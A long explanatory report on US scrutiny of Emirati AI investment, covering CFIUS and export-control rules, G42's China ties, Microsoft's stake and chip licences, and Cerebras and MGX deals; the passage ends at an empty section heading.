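# US national security scrutiny of Emirati AI investment: G42, Microsoft and MGX

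## The Emirati companies and the two US instruments of control

Companies from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have bought shares in American artificial intelligence (AI) businesses and bought American AI chips. Since 2023 the US government and Congress have examined whether these deals could give China access to chips, models or technical knowledge that Washington wants to keep from it. Most of the attention has gone to two Abu Dhabi companies: G42, which builds AI systems and data centres, and MGX, which invests in AI.

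Two bodies of US law affect these companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment in American businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls that limit which American technology may go abroad. A deal can be subject to CFIUS review, export controls, both or neither.

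### G42, MGX and Sheikh Tahnoon

G42 was founded in 2018. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the company's business as AI, cloud computing, data analytics and digital infrastructure in *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. G42's subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud and AI computing, so it is the part of the group that most needs advanced chips.

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, also calls him the controlling shareholder. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, took a stake in G42 in 2020, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake holds one too, according to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX*. Microsoft took a stake in 2024.

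Accounts differ on who is behind MGX. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting* that a government council on AI set up the company in March 2024 through a partnership between Mubadala and G42. The Edge Malaysia reported at the time, citing unnamed people, that the first money would be new capital from Abu Dhabi's government and that Mubadala and G42 would keep their existing portfolios. Five Senate Democrats, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), call MGX "a UAE state-backed investment company". They do not call it Sheikh Tahnoon's property but, relying on press reports, name him as the backer of a different purchase, a 49% stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture.

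Sheikh Tahnoon chaired MGX's first board meeting and was still chairman in September 2025, when *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (Khan, 2025) reported on another. *Abu Dhabi forms global technology investment company* (Middle East AI News) lists the chief executives of Mubadala and G42 and the head of Abu Dhabi's finance department as other members of the original board. A serving security official therefore chairs both G42, which wants American chips, and MGX, which buys shares in American companies. MGX's ownership still matters in law, separately from who founded, funded or chairs it, because one of the duties to notify CFIUS depends on the percentage of votes a foreign state holds in the investor.

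### CFIUS and foreign money coming in

An earlier Emirati deal helped shape CFIUS. After a UAE firm proposed to buy the commercial operations of six American ports, Congress gave the committee a formal basis in statute in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). A 2018 law extended the committee's reach to some minority stakes. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, and its nine voting members include the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses BIS.

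CFIUS can review any deal that could put a US business under foreign control. According to *Control* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a dominant minority of the votes can be enough to give a holder control, even if the holder never uses it.

Smaller stakes come under review only if the company is a "TID US business", one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and only if the investor gets something more than shares. The regulation, which appears in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, requires at least one of these rights:

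- a seat or an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate a director;
- access to technical information that the company has not made public;
- a part in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or personal data, other than by voting shares.

CFIUS jurisdiction does not require a minimum percentage stake. It covers a 2% stake that comes with a board observer, but may not cover a much larger stake that carries none of these rights and does not amount to control. An investment made through a fund can also fall outside its jurisdiction. In one example in the eCFR, CFIUS has no jurisdiction over the indirect stake of a foreign investor who sits on a fund's advisory board but cannot direct the fund, see the target company's private technical information or place anyone on the company's board.

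Whether an investment is passive can be disputed. In 2026 the media company Paramount maintained that a merger with money from three sovereign wealth funds needed no CFIUS review, since the funds would have neither board seats nor governance rights. *Elizabeth Warren and Other Democrats Press Treasury Secretary*, from Rep. Liccardo's office, describes a letter in which congressional Democrats answered that the 2018 law also covers some investments without those rights. Although the case does not involve AI, an Emirati fund buying a stake in an AI developer without such rights could make Paramount's argument.

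CFIUS also has jurisdiction over some purchases and leases of land, mainly near military sites, ports and airports. Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can qualify for exemptions from parts of the regime, but the UAE is not on CFIUS's list of eligible countries.

#### When the parties must file

Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals. Companies file anyway because clearance limits what CFIUS can do later, whereas it can review a deal it was never notified of indefinitely, even after closing. The eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires filing in two situations, normally at least 30 days before the deal closes.

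One concerns state money. The parties must file if a foreign investor is acquiring 25% or more of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state holds 49% or more of the votes in that investor. The eCFR's *Substantial interest* gives examples of how to count through a chain of companies. If a government holds 75% of company B, and B holds 51% of company A, which is buying the American shares, then B is A's parent. A parent's holding counts as 100%, so the government has 75% of A. If B holds only 49% of A, it is no longer the parent, and the government's share falls to 75% of 49%, or 36.75%, which is below the 49% threshold. Phrases like "founding partner" and "state-backed" do not establish whether a state's share of MGX reaches that threshold. A state investor that takes a few per cent of an AI company does not meet the 25% test, however much of the investor the state owns.

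The other duty has no such minimum and is based on export law. The parties must file if the US business makes a critical technology that would need government authorisation to go to the investor, and the investor is gaining control or one of the rights listed above. They must assess the need for authorisation as if the investor itself were receiving the technology, based on its principal place of business. Most exceptions in the export rules do not remove this duty. One that does, Strategic Trade Authorization, became available to UAE government agencies and approved companies in July 2026. G42 and Core42 are not approved for it, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

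#### Review, conditions and the President's power

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full written notice. A notice opens a 45-day review, in which the committee considers the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the business and the consequences for national security, using a threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence. If a risk remains, or if a foreign government controls the deal, a 45-day investigation follows. Extraordinary circumstances can add 15 days, and the President then has 15 more to decide, for a total of 120 days. The process can take longer because parties may withdraw a notice and file again. The Congressional Research Service found that parties withdrew 49 notices during the investigation stage in 2024 and refiled most of them.

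CFIUS can clear a risky deal on conditions, set out in a mitigation agreement, and appoint an agency to monitor them. It did so for 25 notices in 2024, or 12% of the total. The law firm O'Melveny, in *A New Paradigm for CFIUS* (2025), notes that the statute leaves "national security" undefined and that courts do not review the merits of a decision, so a company that dislikes the terms can do little except abandon the deal. O'Melveny also advises investors to consider whether their home government is negotiating trade or other agreements with the administration, in case the review becomes a bargaining tool. This is general legal advice, not evidence about any Emirati case, though the UAE has had much to negotiate.

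If the committee cannot resolve its concerns, the President can prohibit the transaction. The President must find both that there is credible evidence the investor might act to harm national security and that no other law gives adequate authority to address the risk. By April 2026, Presidents had prohibited transactions 11 times, mostly involving Chinese buyers and never an Emirati one. The President can also order a buyer to divest a completed purchase. In February 2026 the Justice Department went to court for the first time to enforce such an order, against a Chinese owner, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

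Emirati investors go through this process regularly. According to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, they accounted for 18 notices in 2025, behind China with 33 and Japan with 23, and the UAE was among the top three countries by number of distinct transactions. The Treasury has also been preparing a faster route for investors from allied and partner countries, including sovereign wealth funds. Pillsbury notes that the presidential memorandum behind this route makes access depend on avoiding partnerships with US adversaries. For an Abu Dhabi fund, that mainly means China.

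Very little of the CFIUS process is public. The statute forbids disclosure of what parties file, and CFIUS reads that prohibition broadly, so it will not confirm that a filing exists, that a review has ended or that it imposed conditions. The companies may disclose a review, which is how the public learned of the one into G42's stake in the American chip designer Cerebras. If they don't, outsiders cannot tell whether CFIUS cleared a deal or never examined it.

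### Export licences and technology going out

BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose. The EAR sort countries into lettered Country Groups. They also include the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom controlled exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses.

The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another, or handing it to a new user in the same country, can require permission. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border.

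An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS and identifies the recipient and end users. BIS consults other departments and reviews the application under a policy for that kind of item and destination. Depending on the policy, BIS may presume approval, presume denial, or judge each case on its facts. It can grant the licence with or without conditions, refuse it, or return the application without a decision. For AI chips in a data centre, conditions can cover the number of chips, the customers who may use them, physical and network security, and reporting. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

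In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed controls aimed at China on advanced computing items, the category in the Export Administration Regulations for powerful AI chips and the servers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belonged to the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. This covered the UAE, which was in neither favoured group and was in D:4, a group that exists because of concern about missile technology. From 17 November 2023, therefore, an American company needed a licence to send such chips to Abu Dhabi.

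The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explained the wider list, which had little to do with missiles, as a way to reach countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China, and used the UAE as its example. Licence applications for countries outside D:5, the arms-embargo group that includes China, had a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in D:5 or Macau, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). On paper, G42 was therefore well placed to get licences. But the rule let Washington review each large order first, and take its time or ask for something in return. That arrangement lasted until July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE to group A:5 and exempted its government, G42 and Core42 from chip licences.

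### Which way the deal runs

CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* reported that Microsoft's April 2024 investment bought a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. CFIUS can review a foreign investor's minority stake in an American company when it comes with a board seat. In this deal an American company invested in an Emirati one, so there was no US business to review. Congress has since passed a law on American investment abroad, but it is about China.

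The US government had leverage over the deal because G42 wanted American processors, which needed export licences after November 2023. Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a set of binding security commitments that they drew up in consultation with both governments. It resembles a CFIUS mitigation agreement in content, but only the two companies are parties to it. If G42 broke it, Washington's most obvious remedy would be to refuse the next licence.

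When G42 or MGX buys shares in an American company, CFIUS may have jurisdiction, depending on the rights that come with the shares, but the purchase itself does not export any chips. If the same company then builds a data centre in Abu Dhabi, export controls apply to the chips for it. CFIUS clearance and an export licence are separate approvals, and neither substitutes for the other. CFIUS suggests that parties who need both apply to the other agencies first, since their reviews may take longer.

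### Diversion

Both instruments stem from a worry about diversion, the risk that technology the United States let an Emirati partner have will end up serving China.

The simplest form is physical, with someone in the UAE shipping the chips onward. The country is a major trading hub, and BIS acknowledged that illicit procurement networks might exploit its transport links in the same notice that relaxed the rules, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Export law suits this case well because onward shipment without permission is a violation and an inspector can count servers in a known building. Small consignments that pass through traders are harder to track.

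Chinese users can also rent the computing power remotely. A company in Shenzhen that pays for time on a cluster in Abu Dhabi can train a model there while every chip stays at its licensed location. A licence requirement on hardware shipments does not prevent this by itself, so the government has to control who uses the data centre, and depends on the operator to know its customers. In 2026 BIS confirmed that chips destined for firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or Macau need a licence anywhere outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. That stops a Chinese subsidiary in Dubai from buying the chips without a licence, but a customer who rents computing time does not receive any chips.

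Know-how is the hardest to police. Engineers who work beside an American partner learn how to build and run large AI systems, and they can take that knowledge to another employer or share it with another partner. The deemed-export rules cover the controlled part of this knowledge, and CFIUS can act where an investor gains access to private technical information. Much practical skill falls under neither and leaves no shipping record. The worry had a specific basis in G42's case because the company had, according to Lim, extensive links to Chinese firms, including ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the genetics company BGI.

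## G42's ties to China and the Microsoft investment, 2022 to 2025

G42 did a good deal of business with Chinese companies, much of it documented in company registers and press releases. The more serious claims, that its technology improved Chinese missiles or that Americans' genetic data could reach the Chinese government through G42, come from unnamed officials who described secret intelligence to newspapers. G42 acknowledges having had Chinese partners but denies the allegations that tie it to the Chinese state and military.

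### Huawei, BGI and Peng Xiao's earlier companies

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker sanctioned by the United States, supplied G42's technology infrastructure. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, told the New York Times in 2023 that the company was working with Microsoft to replace an older supplier's equipment, which included Chinese hardware. He added that G42's operations complied with regulations (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*).

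G42 also announced a joint Covid testing laboratory with BGI in 2020 and partnered with it again in March 2023 on the Emirati Genome Program, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. That same month, BIS put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List because it saw a risk that their genetic data would help the Chinese government monitor people. The listing did not prohibit G42 from working with BGI.

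G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, attracted suspicion because of his earlier career. Born in China, he studied in the United States and became chief technology officer of the American software firm MicroStrategy. In 2015 he took over Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati firm DarkMatter. The Wire China, a news site, examined corporate records in late 2023 and found that Pegasus had opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 with Xiao as executive director. It could not establish what the subsidiary did. In 2017 Pegasus agreed with Huawei to develop technology for smart cities and public safety. The Wire China also found two G42 subsidiaries in China. A former chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI firm that Washington had sanctioned over the surveillance of Uyghurs, ran both.

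DarkMatter is notorious mainly for spying for the UAE. The Wire China cites a Reuters investigation which found that the firm had recruited veterans of US intelligence, and that the system they built later served for spying on the Emirati government's opponents. The New York Times reported that the government also spied through ToTok, a messaging app that G42 and Xiao helped create and that used technology from a Chinese firm, Beijing Yeecall. These episodes are relevant to whether Washington should trust Xiao with sensitive technology, but they are not evidence that he passed any to China.

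In its January 2024 *Statement on the New York Times article and the letter*, G42 denied the allegations about its "supposed connections" to the Chinese government and military industry. It acknowledged some Chinese partners, which it called standard practice among global technology companies, but said that since 2022 it had chosen not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technology. That claim is hard to reconcile with two deals from 2023, when G42 made the genome agreement with BGI and its investment fund took a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance. It is true only if genome sequencing and fund investments do not count as advanced technology.

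### Claims from American intelligence

The New York Times made the government's concerns public on 27 November 2023. In *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China*, Mazzetti and Wong reported that American officials feared G42 could become a channel for advanced technology to reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Two officials told them that intelligence reports also warned that the genetic data of millions of Americans and others might reach Beijing through G42's dealings with Chinese firms. The CIA had written a classified profile of Xiao, but its conclusions were unclear. These were warnings about possible transfers, not findings that data or technology had been transferred.

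Xiao replied two days later at a conference in Abu Dhabi. He said he had not finished reading the article, and confirmed that he had given up his American citizenship to become an Emirati. He said G42 kept its American partners' data safe, but no longer had that kind of control once data or models reached a client.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that, according to intelligence American agencies gathered in 2022, G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to two sources cited in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American officials believed the technology would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

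The Financial Times relied on six people familiar with the intelligence but could not establish whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology. The UAE may not have broken any law, and officials at the time disagreed about how seriously to take the intelligence. G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and questioned the sources' motives, according to the Indian news site India.com (2025). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that wants tighter controls on exports to the Gulf, called the report unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) but still urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

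Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE* has since overstated the claim by describing what G42 provided as American technology. Middle East Eye and India.com, summarising the same newspaper report, describe it as G42's. The difference matters legally because US export controls would not normally cover software that G42 had written itself.

### The Gallagher letter

Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 3 January 2024. He asked her department to investigate export control risks at G42 and complained that BIS had placed no restrictions on G42, DarkMatter or their affiliates.

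Gallagher drew on documents his committee had reviewed and on press reports, including from The Wire China and the New York Times. He wrote that Xiao belonged to a large network of Emirati and Chinese companies that developed technology with both civilian and military uses and supported China's armed forces and human rights abuses. Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI did business with G42, and he saw a significant risk that their products would reach G42's Chinese affiliates. He also argued that G42's computing capacity would help BGI exploit genetic data it had already collected from Americans.

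Much of the letter concerns universities. In June 2023, G42 signed a research partnership with Petuum, an AI company that came out of Carnegie Mellon University and whose early investors included the Chinese company Tencent. Petuum's founder and Xiao both held senior posts at an AI university in Abu Dhabi that had ties to Chinese universities subject to US export controls. Gallagher asked BIS to find out whether these relationships were being used to transfer technology illegally, but did not claim that they were.

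He also mentioned a scientist who had done Pentagon-funded research at the University of California, Los Angeles, while taking part in a Chinese state talent programme, and later set up a laboratory in Beijing. The committee's press summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accuses the scientist of stealing American research, but Gallagher's letter does not.

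Gallagher asked Commerce to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, together with 13 subsidiaries and affiliates:

- five DarkMatter companies, in Guangzhou, Hong Kong, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu;
- Pegasus Technology (Beijing), where Xiao was executive director;
- G42's own Chinese subsidiaries, G42 Shanghai Investment and Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology;
- Beijing Yeecall, whose technology went into ToTok, and Guangzhou HeyGears, a 3D printing firm in which G42 had invested and where Xiao was vice chairman;
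- the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Presight AI and Hayat BioTech, which belonged to G42's research, data analysis and health care businesses.

He wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February for any company that Commerce decided not to list.

G42 stayed off the list. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that on 10 February Gallagher welcomed the news that G42 had sold its Chinese holdings. The Washington Institute attributes the sale to combined pressure from Congress and the White House, and argues that action against G42 as a whole was never realistic because the company is so important to the UAE's AI plans. The letter may have hastened the sale, but it came after Xiao's December 2023 promise about Chinese hardware and so cannot explain it. White House officials had reportedly raised their concerns with Sheikh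 Tahnoon that June.

### A sale that stayed in the family

When Xiao announced that G42 would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, he told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023). Two months later G42's $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund, said it had "divested from all its investments in China" but would not discuss individual deals. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the sale included the ByteDance shares, according to the Financial Times (*Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*).

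In July, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, a new investment firm in Abu Dhabi, had taken over the management of 42XFund, according to people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg described the fund as having stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. If it still held those stakes, it had not sold all its Chinese investments in February.

Lunate and G42 are also both under Sheikh Tahnoon's control. Bloomberg describes Lunate as a unit of International Holding Company, a conglomerate he chairs. His private firm, Royal Group, owns most of that conglomerate and is also G42's parent. The Circuit's *Lunate's $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse* also traces Lunate's ownership to Royal Group, but through another company, Chimera.

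On this evidence, G42 transferred its Chinese holdings to a company under related control. G42 itself may have given them up, but they remained among its chairman's business interests. The fund disclosed no individual sales, so some stakes could have gone to outside buyers.

Whether G42 broke a promise is less clear. The company had agreed to divest from China after talks with the Commerce Department, but the agreement was secret and Bloomberg could not determine exactly what it covered. The Senate Banking Democrats treat the move as an attempt to hide G42's ties to Beijing. Bloomberg's reporting supports the claim of common control but does not establish the motive. A minority stake in ByteDance would not by itself give the Chinese company access to chips in Abu Dhabi. The episode is stronger evidence of how literally G42 read its commitments than of any route for diverting chips.

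### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

The Biden administration also needed to know whether G42 was keeping its other promises. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal described how the administration had tried to find out, and Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* retells that account at length.

In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. The administration had discussed putting G42 on the Entity List but decided to try persuasion first. In June American officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42, and he accepted them. Estevez later concluded that the company was keeping its word. Others in the government doubted this, and the White House turned to the CIA, which sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi as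 station chief under cover of an embassy post.

Gannon collected intelligence on G42 while explaining to Sheikh Tahnoon and Xiao what Washington wanted. Xiao assured him that Americans could inspect the company's data centres and speak to its staff. When intelligence contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon passed hints to G42 or to Emirati officials, and the problems soon disappeared. G42 later said it had removed about $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, according to the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il (2026).

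Supporters of cooperation thought this approach kept an important state on the American side. Critics in the administration believed Gannon had grown too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped Washington ignore signs of G42's remaining ties to China. Whatever his motives, his method had a weakness, because a company that learns which of its dealings the CIA has noticed can either end them or hide them better, and an outsider may not be able to tell which it has done.

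His opinion nevertheless carried weight in Washington. Officials at the National Security Council who favoured the UAE generally distrusted the CIA's analysts, so they asked Gannon for his personal view. In June 2024, while still a serving officer, he flew to Washington with Sheikh Tahnoon on an Emirati royal jet for a meeting at which Xiao warned that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek could threaten America's lead unless the United States worked with G42. Gannon retired in summer 2025, according to the Middle East Institute, and has since helped connect American companies with Emirati officials, as NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* reports.

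### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

The changes at G42 helped lead to Microsoft's April 2024 investment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. FDD writes that the administration held the investment back until G42 made concessions, including the promise to remove Huawei's equipment.

Microsoft announced that it was buying a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, but did not give the size of the stake. Its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This arguably did more for American security than the board seat, because an American company would now run systems that had depended on Chinese equipment. The announcement also mentions medical research on Azure using anonymised data from the Emirati Genome Program,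 on which G42 had partnered with BGI a year earlier.

The two companies backed the deal with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), whose text they have not published. What is known of its terms comes mostly from Microsoft. In a blog post of November 2025, Microsoft wrote that the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards in these areas:

- cybersecurity and physical security;
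- export controls and technology transfer;
- data protection and responsible AI;
- checks on who their customers are.

Microsoft also wrote that it had consulted members of Congress from both parties and revised the draft in response, and that it had built a compliance system based on auditing standards. It did not explain who carries out the audits, whether either government sees the results, or what happens if G42 breaks the terms. As a shareholder in G42, Microsoft profits from the growth of the company whose compliance it has to enforce, although it also risks losing its own export licences if it ignores violations.

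The White House defended the deal mainly as a way to displace Huawei. Lim reported that in June 2024 its technology adviser, Tarun Chhabra, called Microsoft's role as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development". He argued that Washington had an interest in trusted digital infrastructure wherever it had a strong military or economic presence. This argument applies to G42 but not to the UAE as a whole. The Emirati telecoms company Etisalat hired Huawei in 2019 to build 5G towers, and the Washington Institute counted further Emirati deals with Huawei in 2023 and early 2024. The CSIS paper *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* recommends that American officials ask what the UAE is doing about the Chinese ties of technology companies other than G42.

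House Republicans wanted a more formal check. On 10 July 2024 Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor at the China committee, wrote to National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. They understood that Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42 in the deal's first phase, and that the companies and officials were negotiating a second. The second phase would involve export-restricted chips and model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained AI model has learned, according to The Japan Times (2024).

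The two chairmen asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the intelligence agencies as a whole, to examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, military and government, and the risk that American hardware or research would reach China. They wanted the results before any technology, services or research went to G42, and a briefing before the second phase began. They did not ask Sullivan to stop the deal. The assessment would have put the analysts' judgement on the record. Weeks earlier, supporters of the deal had sought Gannon's personal view instead. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon also doubted whether G42 would fully separate from China.

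### Chips for Microsoft's own data centres

The administration approved an export licence in September 2024, two months after the letter. It covered a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates, according to Axios (2024), which learned the conditions from unnamed sources. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries in group D:5, which includes China, as well as anyone on the Entity List, under Treasury sanctions or working for an organisation headquartered in China. It also could not let people from D:5 countries use the facility to train AI models, a restriction that addresses remote access.

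In its November 2025 post, Microsoft said licences from the Biden administration had let it accumulate computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, using a mix of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s. It said the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, in the form of the much more advanced GB300. Together the licences allow almost four times the earlier computing power. Because one GB300 does the work of many A100s, the second approval covers far fewer than 60,400 actual chips.

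Microsoft described the conditions only in general terms. It wrote that the earlier licences had required substantial work on cybersecurity and national security, and that the 2025 approvals rested on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Microsoft planned to put $15.2 billion into the UAE between 2023 and 2029, about ten times what it had paid for its stake in G42.

The newly approved chips had not yet been shipped to the UAE when Microsoft published these figures. Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* reported that Smith told Reuters they would ship within months and go into Microsoft's own data centres. Microsoft uses its chips in the country to run AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and works with G42 to serve Emirati businesses and government bodies. G42 can thus help sell AI services without possessing the hardware that runs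 them. Microsoft called the 2025 approval a "first step" towards wider Emirati access, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*.

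## Emirati stakes in US AI companies and the part CFIUS played, 2024 to 2026

While Microsoft was seeking licences to ship chips to Abu Dhabi, Emirati investors were investing in American chip designers, model developers and data centres. G42's agreement to buy $335 million of shares in the chip designer Cerebras is one of the smallest of these deals but the best documented, because Cerebras wanted to list on the stock market and had to tell investors about its dealings with G42 and CFIUS.

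### Cerebras and its largest customer

Cerebras, a Californian company, makes AI processors the size of a dinner plate, each from a whole silicon wafer. When it published its plans to go public in September 2024, it depended on G42 for most of its sales. According to the *Risk Factors* section of its prospectus, G42 accounted for 83% of revenue in 2023 and 87% (about $119 million of $136.4 million) in the first half of 2024.

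G42 had agreed in May 2024 to buy another $1.43 billion of products and services from Cerebras. It also agreed to pay $335 million for about 22.9 million new shares, which would give it more than 5% of the company. If further orders passed $500 million, G42 could buy extra shares at a 17.5% discount, up to a tenth of the value of those orders.

Under the original terms, G42 would have bought voting shares in Cerebras, and the purchase needed CFIUS approval. If approval had not come by 28 February 2025, Cerebras would have issued non-voting securities with the same economic rights instead. By September 2024, the plan had changed to giving G42 a non-voting class of stock. The companies had already notified CFIUS of the investment. They amended their notice, argued that non-voting shares should not require a review, and asked in September to withdraw the filing, according to XM's *Cerebras likely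 to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*.

Their argument was reasonable but not conclusive. Without votes, G42 would have found it harder to control Cerebras. But CFIUS can also review a non-controlling stake in a company with critical technology if the stake carries certain rights, such as access to private technical information, and those rights do not depend on votes. Cerebras very probably counted as such a company, because its chips need export licences for many destinations. G42 was also a close technical partner, so CFIUS could reasonably have asked whether it was learning about the technology as a customer or as an investor.

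Cerebras had a licence to export one of its systems, the CS-2, to G42 in the UAE, but every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or due to go there, so those sales needed no export licence. This kept the hardware within reach of American inspectors, though computers in the United States can be used remotely from anywhere.

#### The delay and the clearance

In March 2025 the CFIUS review was still delaying Cerebras's IPO. Reuters' *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) attributed the delay to worries about G42's links to China and to unfilled posts in the new administration.

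Cerebras announced on 31 March that it had obtained clearance to sell the shares to G42, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee. That could mean CFIUS examined the purchase and found no unresolved risk, or that it accepted that non-voting shares were outside its jurisdiction. It is also not publicly known whether CFIUS imposed conditions.

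Cerebras did not go public that year despite the clearance. It raised $1.1 billion privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion and withdrew its IPO registration days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). In December, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that G42 no longer appeared among the company's investors. A G42 affiliate had bought a 1% stake for $40 million in 2021. Neither company explained the change to Semafor, so it is unclear whether G42 left because of the scrutiny. Cerebras went public in May 2026 at $185 a share, which valued it at $56 billion, according to The Information.

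Cerebras still depended on Abu Dhabi for most of its revenue after G42 ceased to be a shareholder. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) shows G42's share of revenue falling from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but another 62% in 2025 came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Gallagher had raised this Abu Dhabi university in his letter about G42, and Cerebras treats it and G42 as related parties. Together they supplied 86% of revenue, about the same as G42 alone a year earlier. A contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion should reduce that proportion. CFIUS had spent months reviewing G42's share purchase, but it has no general power over whom an American company sells to.

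### MGX's stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

MGX has invested on a much larger scale. It first bought into OpenAI in 2024 and has since backed two of OpenAI's rivals, xAI and Anthropic. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese) describes MGX's part in the four large funding rounds of 2026. The sums in the table are totals from all investors, except the figure for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture, which is MGX's own commitment of about $7 billion, according to press reports.

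| Date | Investment | Total raised | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Participant |
| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Participant |
| January 2025 | Stargate | Not a funding round | Founding investor, reportedly about $7 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | Co-leader |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-leader |
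| Later in 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Participant |

The four rounds of 2026 raised $237 billion in total. MGX supplied only part of that and has not said how much. Its first fund closed with $49 billion from investors, $4 billion above target, and had by then invested in 14 companies. If MGX had put the entire fund into those four rounds, it would have provided about a fifth of the money. That figure is only a rough guide because MGX may also invest from outside the fund.

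MGX bought additional shares in the offering when Anthropic listed in November 2026. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX's holding had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the close on 19 November. The holding itself must be worth more than that, because the gain excludes what MGX paid. MGX has not published the number of shares it owns.

### Which of these deals CFIUS could review

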